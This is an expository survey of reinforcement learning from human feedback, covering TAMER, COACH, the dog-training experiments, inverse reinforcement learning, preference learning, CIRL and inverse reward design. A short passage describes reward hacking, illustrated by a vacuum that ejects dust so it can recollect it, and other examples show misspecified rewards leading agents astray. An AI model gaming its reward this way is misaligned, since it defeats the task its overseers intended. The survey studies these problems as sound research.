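Knox and Stone designed TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement") for what they called the shaping problem, using "shaping" in the animal trainer's sense of rewarding successive improvements. An agent observes a series of states and chooses an action in each. A trainer who understands a "predefined performance metric" watches and occasionally sends positive or negative numbers that rate the agent's recent actions. The agent has to learn the policy that scores best on the metric without seeing the metric itself.

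They listed four expected benefits, in this order:

1. The agent needs fewer samples to learn a good policy.
2. The agent can learn without a coded evaluation function, such as a reward function.
3. People without technical skills can teach the policies they prefer, and can change their minds about what they want.
4. The agent can learn in more complex domains than it could on its own.

The first benefit is the speed-up justification, and the second and third belong to the specification justification. The speed-up justification was also made first. In *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) point out that computing power keeps getting cheaper but experience does not. A robot that acts ten times per second needs about 17 minutes to collect ten thousand samples, however fast its processor is.

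### How TAMER learns

TAMER learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts how much the trainer will approve of action a in state s. At each time step, the agent does the following:

1. It adds up the feedback h that has arrived since the previous step.
2. If h is not zero, it calculates the error, which is h minus the approval it had predicted, and adjusts Ĥ to make the error smaller.
3. It observes the new state and predicts the trainer's approval of each available action.
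4. It takes the action with the highest prediction.

The agent skips the adjustment when h is zero because a silent trainer may be distracted, or may already be satisfied.

Suppose the corridor robot starts with predictions of zero for both moves from square 5 and steps away from the charger. The trainer sends −1. If the robot corrects half of each error, its prediction for that move falls to −0.5, and the next time it is on square 5 it will step toward the charger. The robot always takes the action with the highest prediction, so it tries something new only when disapproval has lowered that prediction below an alternative's. Knox and Stone found this sufficient for their tasks, but warned that it could miss good actions that the trainer doesn't know about.

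TAMER chooses each action by the approval it expects for that action alone, whereas Q-learning would also count the approval it expects later. Knox and Stone argued that an attentive trainer has already taken an action's long-term effects into account. Knox and colleagues give the example of a checkers trainer who criticises a move that loses no pieces but will lead to trouble later. With a reward only for winning, the agent would have to work out which moves caused a loss. If the trainer has already done this, the agent only has to predict the trainer's feedback on each move, which is an ordinary supervised learning problem.

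A TAMER agent chooses its next move by comparing only the approval it expects for each option. This also avoids the endless loops that can occur when an agent accumulates praise, because the trainer only has to prefer moving on to going back.

Knox and colleagues also tried predicting approval from the state alone, and the agent learned almost nothing. To teach a policy that way, a trainer would have to rank all the states correctly. When the model includes actions too, the trainer only has to make the best action score highest in each state.

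Some tasks move too fast for a trainer to judge each action separately. The Tetris agent made less than one move per second, but the agent driving the underpowered car (a standard test called Mountain Car) acted about every 150 milliseconds. By the time a trainer pressed a key, the car had taken several more actions. TAMER therefore shares the feedback among recent time steps. A step that began tᵢ seconds before the key press and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it receives the credit:

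cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ

Here f is the probability density of the trainer's reaction time, so cᵢ is the probability that the trainer was reacting to that step. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If a key press comes at the end of a step, that step gets no credit, because the assumed delay is never as short as 0.15 seconds. The step before it gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each. The agent averages the features of these steps, weighted by credit, and makes a single adjustment.

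### A known goal that the agent could not see

Nine people trained Tetris agents and nineteen trained Mountain Car agents. The experimenters told the trainers to earn the highest possible score in each episode, by clearing lines in Tetris and by getting up the hill quickly in Mountain Car. The software tracked this score, but the agents did not learn from it as a coded reward. Instead, the trainers conveyed a goal that the experimenters had already set.

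The experiments tested the first benefit more fully than the second and third. They showed that TAMER agents could learn without access to a reward function and that people who could not program could train the agents. But all the trainers had the same instructions, so the experiments did not show people teaching policies of their own choice, although TAMER would have allowed it.

Knox and Stone compared their Tetris results with published results for agents that learned without a trainer:

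| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Lines per game at peak | Games needed to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

The TAMER figures come from each trainer's third attempt, after two practice runs, so they exclude the time people spent learning to train. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the agent play better.

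The contrast was smaller in Mountain Car, where Knox and Stone compared TAMER with two versions of the algorithm SARSA(λ), one tuned to do well over the first three episodes and the other over twenty. TAMER agents did better on average than the three-episode version throughout. They also beat the twenty-episode version for the first five episodes, after which the two performed about equally well. Agents taught by the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than the twenty-episode version. Knox and Stone concluded that people were most useful early in learning, which led to their later work on combining approval with the environment's reward.

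The speed-up justification was still prominent in 2017, when Deep TAMER replaced the simple model of the trainer with a deep neural network. Its designers noted that deep reinforcement learning needs large amounts of training data, and presented human input as a way to make agents learn faster. They added that feedback is especially useful when people cannot demonstrate a task. With 15 minutes of feedback, the agent learned to play the Atari game Bowling better than humans do. Bowling has a score, so this trainer too was helping an agent toward a known goal.

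### Three readings of a person's reward

The same key press means different things in Cobot and TAMER. If a trainer approves when the corridor robot steps from square 5 to square 4, that approval has at least three possible meanings.

- **A reward to accumulate.** Approval is valuable in itself, and the robot should collect as much as it can over time. It may learn to step back to square 5 so that it can earn the approval again. Cobot's algorithm used this reading, and Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, note that psychologists have often assumed people and animals learn from feedback in this way.
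- **A label on an action.** Stepping toward the charger was the right thing to do on square 5. The robot should do it whenever it is there, and has no reason to go back for more approval. TAMER uses this reading.
- **A message about a goal.** The trainer wants something, and the approval is evidence of what it is. The robot may conclude that it should go to the charger, and apply this on squares it has never visited.

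Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), describe a learner that infers the teacher's target policy, π\*, from the history of interaction, h. With fᵢ standing for the feedback on action aᵢ in state sᵢ, the learner applies Bayes' rule:

P(π\* | h) ∝ P(π\*) × P(f₀ | s₀, a₀, π\*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π\*) × …

Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to two goals, reaching the charger and reaching square 3, and assumes that its trainer gives the appropriate response 90 percent of the time. Approval of the step from 5 to 4 fits both goals equally well. Disapproval of a later step from 3 to 2 has a probability of 10 percent if the goal is the charger and 90 percent if it is square 3. After that disapproval, the robot's confidence in square 3 rises from 50 to 90 percent, and it can infer that it should also turn back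 from square 1, where nobody has corrected it.

This inference depends on the robot's prior beliefs. If it considered every possible policy equally likely, including ones that go left on some squares and right on others for no reason, it could learn nothing about the other squares from feedback about one, and the message would be no more informative than a label.

### How people use reward and punishment

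In 2006, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had people train a Q-learning agent in a virtual kitchen. The agent added the trainer's feedback to the environment's reward and maximized the discounted total. Trainers could also click on an object to give a reward specific to it. Knox and colleagues report that when the agent faced an empty bowl or tray on a shelf, 15 of the 18 trainers gave positive feedback for that object, although the agent had never handled it. After interviewing the trainers, Thomaz and Breazeal concluded that many were rewarding what the agent was about to do.

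This kind of encouragement is about future behaviour, so it doesn't fit as a reward for past behaviour or a label on a completed action. Knox and colleagues compare it to an owner who shouts "No!" at a dog that is staring at a cupcake. The owner doesn't mind the staring but wants to stop the dog from eating the cupcake. An algorithm that credits all feedback to past actions could learn the wrong thing from both the shout and the encouragement.

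In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) designed a task in which a teacher who expects the learner to accumulate rewards should behave differently from one who labels actions. Thirty-nine people trained virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. Each dog had to learn to walk up the left side and along the top to a house in the far corner, avoiding the garden on the other four tiles. Participants watched 24 dogs take one step each and responded on a sliding scale from an electric shock (−1) to treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

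A teacher who labels actions rewards steps along the path toward the house, punishes steps into the garden, and rewards the dog for leaving the garden. A dog that goes up, up, right, down, down and left returns to its starting point with four rewards and two punishments. If all the feedback is at full strength and the discount factor is 0.9, walking home earns 3.44 points and repeating this loop forever earns 4.09. A dog that maximizes its total discounted reward would therefore never go home. A teacher who expected this could reward the dog only for entering the house, or punish it more heavily for entering the garden.

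Of the 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that made the total reward for the loop positive, with an average total of +1.20. About nine in ten said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing, so they didn't think the dogs were too short-sighted to care about future rewards. Only one person's feedback followed the pattern that would suit a learner that accumulates reward.

Seventeen participants labeled actions, rewarding correct steps and punishing incorrect ones. Another seventeen rewarded the dog for stepping onto any part of the path, even when it was walking away from the house. Twelve of this second group had mentioned the house when they described the task beforehand, so most of the group had probably understood the task. Ho and colleagues suggested that they might have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go, or expecting it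 to recognize types of tile. In either case, their feedback was about a general rule.

The 2019 paper reanalysed the same data and added new experiments. One possible objection was that the original scale mixed ordinary rewards and punishments, such as biscuits and shocks, with forms of communication, such as praise and scolding. The researchers therefore gave 40 people a purely physical scale (shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits) and another 40 a purely verbal one. The type of scale made almost no difference, as 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second created loops that a dog seeking to accumulate rewards could exploit.

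The researchers also checked whether people would remove the loops while training a single dog over time. They preprogrammed the dog to improve and then, near the end, to follow the six-step loop. After two days of perfect behaviour, 24 of 37 people still gave the loop a positive total reward, and the average total was +0.67. In a second version with 41 people and seven perfect days, the average fell to +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. People still rewarded the correct steps along the path, but less than before. This counts against the simplest version of the label reading, in which a correct step should earn the same reward on the twelfth day as on the second.

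In a third set of experiments, people trained working learning algorithms, some of which accumulated rewards, so the trainers could notice a problem and adapt. Across all three sets, Ho and colleagues found a strong bias toward using feedback as communication. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found something similar in how people think about punishment in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*. People expected a harmless punishment that conveyed a message to work as well as a harmful one.

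These experiments are good evidence against treating human feedback as a quantity to maximize, at least in small grid worlds. They provide less evidence about where goals come from, because the experimenters told the teachers what the dog should learn, as Knox and Stone had told their trainers. The results therefore concern how people communicate a goal they were given.

### Feedback that depends on the learner

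Knox and colleagues suspected in 2009 that trainers raise their standards as the learner improves. They pointed out that nobody punishes a bright fifth-grader for not knowing calculus or keeps rewarding a high-school senior for long division. If trainers give less reward over time, that alone does not prove the idea, because they might just be getting tired.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested it more directly. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green tiles. The experimenters told them that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed them examples. A bad dog walked straight across the green tiles, an alright dog took an unnecessarily long detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. The dog behaved as described for two episodes, but in the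 third it always took the long detour. The researchers then compared the feedback that participants gave, on a scale from −50 to 50, for the first step of that detour.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to approve of the step when it was an improvement and disapprove otherwise. Tiredness cannot explain this difference, because all participants had trained their dogs for the same number of episodes.

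MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that human feedback resembles the *advantage function*, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the return it can expect if it follows that policy for the first action too. Suppose crossing the green tiles is worth 2 points, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10. The detour has an advantage of +4 for a dog that always crosses the green tiles and −4 for a dog that always takes the shortest route. For a dog that always takes the detour, the advantage is 0. This would explain why Cobot's users stopped giving feedback once it behaved as they wished.

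The experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. Under the formula, the alright dog should have received feedback close to zero, since it was only repeating itself, but people's feedback was clearly negative. They may have been punishing it for failing to improve.

The algorithm COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) is based on this idea. It makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback, by an amount that depends on the size of the signal, so even faint praise makes the action more likely. TAMER treats the same faint praise as a new, lower estimate of the trainer's approval, which can make an action less likely if it earned more praise before.

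The researchers demonstrated the problem on a small wheeled robot. Using TAMER, they gave the robot many rapid rewards for staying still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. But after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove forward, because that single reward had lowered its predicted reward for staying still below its predicted reward for moving. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each, while with TAMER it learned only the three simplest. But the trainer was one of the researchers and used techniques that suited COACH, so the result is weak evidence of how COACH would work with novices.

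An algorithm designed for one kind of feedback can fail with another. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) considers three kinds of feedback from trainers: the immediate reward for each action, a label of right (1) or wrong (0), and the advantage. In a simulated grid of 100 squares, TAMER did badly with immediate rewards because it does not look ahead. Shah and colleagues also showed that the original COACH can settle on an inferior policy with immediate rewards or labels because it ignores the discount factor. Their modified version and Q-learning did well with all three kinds.

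Shah and colleagues' argument for why Q-learning succeeds with right-or-wrong labels assumes that an agent following the target policy keeps earning 1 point at every step forever. The dog experiments don't meet this assumption, because the points stop when the dog enters the house. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking home would earn 3.44 points and circling through the garden would earn 7.04. If the dog kept earning a point per step for staying in the house, going home would be worth 10.

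## The reward function as something to be inferred

In the dog-training experiments, most people used rewards and punishments as messages about what the dog should do. Alongside the work on faster learning, two lines of research applied the same idea to other kinds of human input. Researchers assumed that a reward function already exists in a person's head and that demonstrations and rankings are evidence about it. Safety researchers later treated even a reward function written by an engineer as evidence of this kind.

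### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. According to an article on the forum LessWrong, one of his reasons was scientific, since nobody can directly observe the reward function of a person or animal. Another was that an agent learning from demonstrations could work out the demonstrator's reward function as an intermediate step.

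Andrew Ng and Russell gave the same two uses in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) include foraging bees and songbirds among their examples. A bee has to weigh nectar against the length and danger of the flight, and a biologist has to infer how it makes this trade-off from what bees do. The biologist wants the reward function for its own sake, not to train a robot.

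Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour is optimal. In the simplest case, the reward depends only on the state and the researcher knows the whole policy π. As Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives, the policy is then optimal exactly when no other action would lead, on average, to a more valuable next state:

Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), for every state s and action a

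The sums are over the possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the expected return from s′ under π. Because V depends on the unknown rewards, each inequality rules out some reward functions.

Suppose a person with a remote control always drives the corridor robot toward its charger. The inequalities require each square's neighbour on the charger side to be worth at least as much as its neighbour on the other side. A reward for reaching the charger meets this requirement, and so does a penalty that grows with distance from it. A reward of zero everywhere also works, because it makes every policy equally good. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives this all-zero reward as the reason the method needs a further criterion. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that Russell noticed in 1998 that the problem has no unique answer.

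Ng and Russell added the criterion that the observed policy should beat its alternatives by a wide margin under the chosen reward function. This rules out the all-zero reward, but the criterion comes from the researchers, not the demonstrations.

### Learning to drive from two minutes of driving

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) argued for inferring reward functions because they are often hard to specify manually. Drivers balance speed, following distance, lane position and pedestrian safety, and a reward function needs an exact weight for each. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could write down those weights. They noted that, in practice, engineers adjusted the reward by hand until the behaviour looked right. They considered the difficulty of specifying rewards a significant barrier to wider use of reinforcement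 learning.

They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known *features* of the state, such as "in the right lane" or "touching another car". If φ(s) lists the features of state s and w lists their weights, then R(s) = w · φ(s). A policy's expected return depends only on the weights and on how much of each feature the policy accumulates:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …], and expected return = w · μ(π)

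It follows that an agent whose feature totals match the expert's will earn the same return as the expert, whatever the weights are. The algorithm uses this fact as follows:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and calculate its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is below a chosen limit, ε.
4. Otherwise, train a policy that is optimal for those weights, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

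When the algorithm stops, some mixture of the policies performs within ε of the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, although the inferred reward weights may still be wrong.

Abbeel and Ng first tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions, of which about one in ten carried a reward. They used an exact solver for step 4 because they mainly wanted to know how many times an expert must demonstrate a task. The data they were trying to save were therefore human demonstrations and not environment samples. Their theorem says that the following number of demonstrations, m, is enough with probability 1 − δ, where k is the number of features:

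m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

By this formula, it would take about 100,000 demonstrations to come within 10 percent of the largest possible return with 95 percent probability, given the grid's 64 features and discount factor of 0.99. In the experiment, a few demonstrations were enough to approach the expert's performance, far fewer than three simpler imitation methods needed.

In a second experiment, one of the authors drove a simulated car on a motorway in five styles, for two minutes each. The driver put avoiding collisions first in the "nice" style and hit as many cars as possible in the "nasty" one. The algorithm imitated each style recognizably, with a weight on collisions of −0.077 for the nice style and +0.234 for the nasty one. The demonstrations served to specify the task, since nothing else distinguished one style from another.

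People also made judgements at two other points. Someone inspected the policies at the end and picked one, and the researchers had chosen the features in advance. The features covered only the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane, so a demonstrator who steered gently for the sake of passengers could not have conveyed that preference.

Abbeel and Ng had another reason for learning a reward instead of copying actions. They wrote that reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward function is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a change in how often actions go wrong, which may make a learned policy useless, although the same reward function can be used to train a new one.

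### Rankings instead of numbers

Inverse reinforcement learning needs a demonstrator who can do the task. At a 2011 conference in Athens, two groups presented methods that needed only someone who could rank alternatives.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag wrote *Preference-Based Policy Learning* with swarms of small robots in mind. Swarms are hard to drive by remote control, and an expert may not know what each robot should do to make the group behave well. Simulators were also costly and inaccurate for swarms, partly because the robots differ slightly from one another. They wrote that a suitable reward function is difficult to define and that reinforcement learning has trouble with large numbers of states and actions. In their method, an expert watches a robot carry out a policy and ranks the result against earlier ones.

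The method describes each run by the fraction of time the robot spent in each kind of sensor and motor state. It then looks for weights that give higher scores to the runs the expert ranked higher. Suppose the only states are "blocked" and "clear". In run A the robot is blocked 90 percent of the time, and in run B 40 percent. If the expert prefers B, the method looks for the smallest weights that put B at least one point ahead, which are −1 for "blocked" and +1 for "clear". Run A then scores −0.8 and run B scores 0.2. The robot can now score runs the expert has not seen. A run in which it is blocked 10 percent of the time would score 0.8.

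Between rankings, the robot generates and tries out many new policies, scores them itself, and shows the expert only one, chosen partly for its score and partly for how much it differs from earlier policies. Akrour and colleagues wanted the expert to make only between a few dozen and a couple of hundred rankings, so the method uses extra environment samples to save human labels, whereas Whitehead's critic was meant to save environment samples.

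The tasks were small. In one, a robot had to reach a target in a maze where different places looked alike to its sensors, and in another, two robots had to synchronize their movements. The learned weights also depended on what the expert had seen so far. A kind of state could receive a high weight early in training, when visiting it was an improvement, and lose that weight later. The weights therefore guided the next improvement more than they provided a lasting description of the expert's goal.

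Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, compared actions instead of whole runs. Their agent learned to rank the actions available in each state from most to least promising, building on an existing method that tries out actions by running the task forward from a given state. They justified the approach by noting that many applications have no natural numerical reward. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, added that designers often define rewards arbitrarily because the algorithms require them. A program that plans cancer treatment, for instance, would need to score a patient's death on the same scale as the size of a tumour, whereas a doctor can say which of two outcomes is worse without scoring either.

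Also in 2012, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli had an agent show an expert two short runs from the same starting state and ask which was better. The agent estimated the policy the expert had in mind and chose its questions to need as few as possible. They tested it on four benchmark problems with simulated experts. In their 2017 survey of the field, Christian Wirth and colleagues again gave the difficulty of designing rewards as the field's motivation. They observed that a designer must consider how a reward affects the progress of learning as well as the behaviour it produces.

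The main complaint in this literature was thus the difficulty of choosing numerical rewards, and slow learning was secondary. But for most of the tasks, an engineer could have written down a measure of success with some effort, such as reaching a location in a maze. The experiments support using preferences to specify a task, but provide little evidence about values that apply across tasks.

### A game in which only the human knows the reward

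In 2016 and 2017, Russell, Abbeel and other researchers at Berkeley presented reward inference as a safety problem. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) opens with a warning that the mathematician Norbert Wiener published in 1960. Wiener wrote that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want.

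Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two faults in standard inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that watches someone make coffee and adopts the inferred reward function as its own will try to get coffee for itself. The researchers fixed this by making the robot's objective the human's reward. The standard version also assumes that the demonstrator does the task as efficiently as possible, but a good teacher might slow down, explain a step, or point out the spare coffee.

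Their alternative, *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), is a game with two players, a human H and a robot R:

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

The states S, the transition function T and the discount factor γ work as in an ordinary Markov decision process, except that the next state depends on what both players do. Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions available to the human and the robot. The parameters θ of the reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) represent what the human cares about, and Θ is the set of their possible values. P₀ is the distribution over the starting state and θ.

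At the start, the human knows the reward parameters θ, but the robot does not. At each step both see the state and act, each sees what the other did, and both receive the same reward. The robot must therefore maximize a reward it can only estimate, which gives the human a reason to teach it. Human feedback is justified here purely as a way to specify the reward.

In their example, the two players make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, with θ anywhere between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples whenever θ is below 0.5. The robot then infers that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples.

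If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and the robot's 90 are worth 45.9, a total of 46.92. If the human makes one of each instead, the human earns 1 rather than 1.02, but the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, which brings the total to 51. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), which is less than 51 when θ is above 41/92. By symmetry, the human should make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. The human's best action in this range is chosen to inform the robot, and a robot that took it as ordinary efficient behaviour would misread θ.

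Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 random reward functions. The robot estimated the reward function more accurately and performed better after demonstrations chosen to be informative than after expert demonstrations. An algorithm acting as an ideal teacher played the part of the human, so the experiment does not show how people teach.

A single planner can find the best pair of strategies by solving a problem whose hidden states each combine a world state with a value of θ. The corridor with 11 squares and two possible goals has 22 hidden states. The robot needs to keep only the current state and a probability for each value of θ, which together summarize everything useful it has seen. The calculation is still hard, because the planner has to choose what the human would do for every possible θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative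 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the complexity by an exponential factor and removed the need to assume a perfectly rational human. Real people do not follow a strategy that a planner has worked out for them, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left this coordination problem for future work.

### The written reward as evidence

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2016, gave the subject some of its vocabulary. A *negative side effect* follows when a designer leaves something important out of a reward function. *Reward hacking* occurs when an agent collects reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, as when a vacuum cleaner ejects dust to collect it again. The paper also discussed *scalable oversight*, the problem of training an agent when people can evaluate only a small part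 of its behaviour. This problem concerns the efficient use of human labels, but it arises because people are needed to judge success.

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) responded by treating the designer's reward function as another piece of human behaviour to interpret. They imagined an engineer, Alice, whose robot must reach a target across dirt and grass. Alice's reward function favours dirt over grass and omits lava, because there is none where the robot trains. The robot later encounters lava and drives into it.

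Their method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environment they have in mind. If w\* stands for the weights Alice really has and w̃ for the ones in the formula, the probability of writing w̃ is:

P(w̃ | w\*, training environment) ∝ exp(β w\* · φ̃)

Here φ̃ lists the expected amount of each feature, such as time on grass, that a robot following w̃ would accumulate in training. The number β represents how good Alice is at designing rewards. The robot can use Bayes' rule to work back from w̃ to a probability for each possible w\*.

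The training environment contains no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero for every formula Alice might have written. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from her choice of w̃, and its uncertainty about lava is unchanged. Alice's preference for dirt over grass did affect the robot's behaviour in training, so the robot can be more confident about that preference. If it plans cautiously, it will go around the lava.

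In simulated tests, this approach substantially outperformed a robot that took the formula literally. In two of the tests, the robot had no ready-made feature for lava and had to detect from raw measurements that the terrain was unfamiliar. A robot this cautious would also tend to avoid harmless surfaces that Alice had not thought of.

Knox and Stone had assumed the coded reward was flawless, but *Inverse Reward Design* treats it as a fallible statement of what a person wants. This later assumption persists in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), which models the true reward as an unknown quantity, too complex to write down exactly, and any reward the agent optimizes as a proxy for it. One method it considers is inferring the proxy from a person's choices between pairs of partial runs.

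### What the data can reveal about a reward

The shaping theorem describes extra rewards that never change which policy is best. This is an obstacle to inferring rewards from behaviour, because watching the best policy cannot reveal whether such extra rewards are present. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows, for several kinds of data, what remains unknown about the reward even when the data is unlimited.

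| Data | What remains unknown about the reward |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any difference that leaves the same actions optimal |
| The policy of a demonstrator who makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | Shaping terms, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| Comparisons of clips of any length, with more errors when the clips are close in value | Only the reward for events that cannot happen |
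| Comparisons of the same clips without errors | The scale of the rewards and, in some environments, everything except their order and which are zero |

A judge who makes errors can reveal more than one who makes none, because the frequency of errors shows how strong a preference is. If someone chooses clip A over clip B 55 percent of the time and clip C over clip B 99 percent of the time, C is probably much better than A. A judge who never erred would choose A and C over B every time. Such choices would reveal the order of the clips but not how much better one is than another, which matters when a robot must choose between a certain second-best outcome and a gamble between the best and the worst. The advantage depends on people's errors following the assumed pattern exactly.

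Much of this uncertainty is harmless if the aim is to produce good behaviour. Abbeel and Ng's driving agent, for example, could match its teacher without recovering the true weights. Skalse and colleagues show that most kinds of data, though not error-free comparisons, determine the reward well enough to find an optimal policy if the environment stays the same.

But the environment often changes. Suppose the corridor robot's wheels slip on one in ten attempts to move forward, and consider two reward functions. The first gives 1 point for moving and 0 for slipping, and the second gives 0 for moving and 9 for slipping. Both average 0.9 points per attempt, so they lead to identical behaviour and no demonstration in this corridor can distinguish them. On a wet floor where the wheels slip half the time, the averages are 0.5 and 4.5. A robot that had learned the second function would now have a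 strong reason to seek out wet floors.

Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Wherever the new environment behaves differently from the old one, a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly could assign the actions any average value. This weakens the claim that rewards transfer better than policies. The result holds when the reward depends on an action's outcome and the data, such as demonstrations, depend only on averages over those outcomes. A person could settle the question immediately by comparing a clip of the robot slipping with one of it moving. Demonstrations in several environments can also help. In 2017 Amin, Jiang and Singh studied an agent that acts for a person in a series of tasks and receives a new demonstration whenever its behaviour falls short of what the person would have done.

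### Goals and mistakes

Observing a person in more environments does not help if the observer doesn't know how competent the person is. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function R combined with a *planner* p, which turns R into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

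Suppose someone with a remote control always drives a robot away from its charger, to the far end of the corridor. The driver may want it at the far end and be good at driving. The driver may want it at the charger and choose the worst move every time. Or the driver may not care where the robot goes and be pressing the button out of habit. All three explanations fit every button press equally well, but a helpful robot would go to the far end under the first and to the charger under the second.

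When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds little more than two minus signs, so the perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. The explanation from habit may be even simpler, since it consists of the policy and a reward of zero. A realistic account of a person is longer because it must include details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann proved the results about simple and reversed explanations for any reasonable programming language, but argued only informally that realistic accounts are complex.

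People infer one another's goals every day and often agree, which is the strongest evidence against a pessimistic reading. Most observers would reject the idea that the driver always picks the worst move, because hardly anyone is so consistently wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that a machine could use such assumptions too. A strong enough assumption can make the problem solvable. Cao and colleagues, for example, resolve the ambiguity for a demonstrator whose behaviour includes a known kind of randomness.

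Such assumptions cannot come from observed behaviour alone, so somebody has to choose them. One could ask the driver, but that requires a further assumption about how far to trust the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

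## The 2017 preference experiments and the cost of human labels

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents by repeatedly showing people two short clips of an agent's behaviour and asking which was better. The agents learned their goals entirely from the answers.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) started from goals that are hard to write down. For example, it isn't clear how to construct a reward function from sensor readings for a robot that cleans tables or scrambles eggs. A rough approximation often leads to behaviour that earns the reward but isn't what anyone wanted. Christiano and colleagues linked this difficulty to wider concerns about a mismatch between human values and the objectives of AI systems. They also wanted to teach behaviour that people can judge but not demonstrate.

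This is the specification justification, but the cost of human feedback mattered too. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that was "economical with user feedback", usable by non-experts and suitable for large problems. Some of their agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and having a person score all of it would have been too expensive. Earlier preference learning had needed few labels on small tasks, often with features that researchers chose by hand. The new system used deep neural networks, which could learn from the screen of a video game.

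### Learning a reward from comparisons

The system trains two neural networks, a policy and a *reward model*, which predicts human judgements and serves as the reward function. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more of the predicted reward.
2. The system selects pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to a person. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie, or answers "can't tell".
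3. The system adjusts the reward model to fit the answers it has collected.

The agent does not wait for the person. It can practise for hours on predicted rewards while the person answers a few hundred questions.

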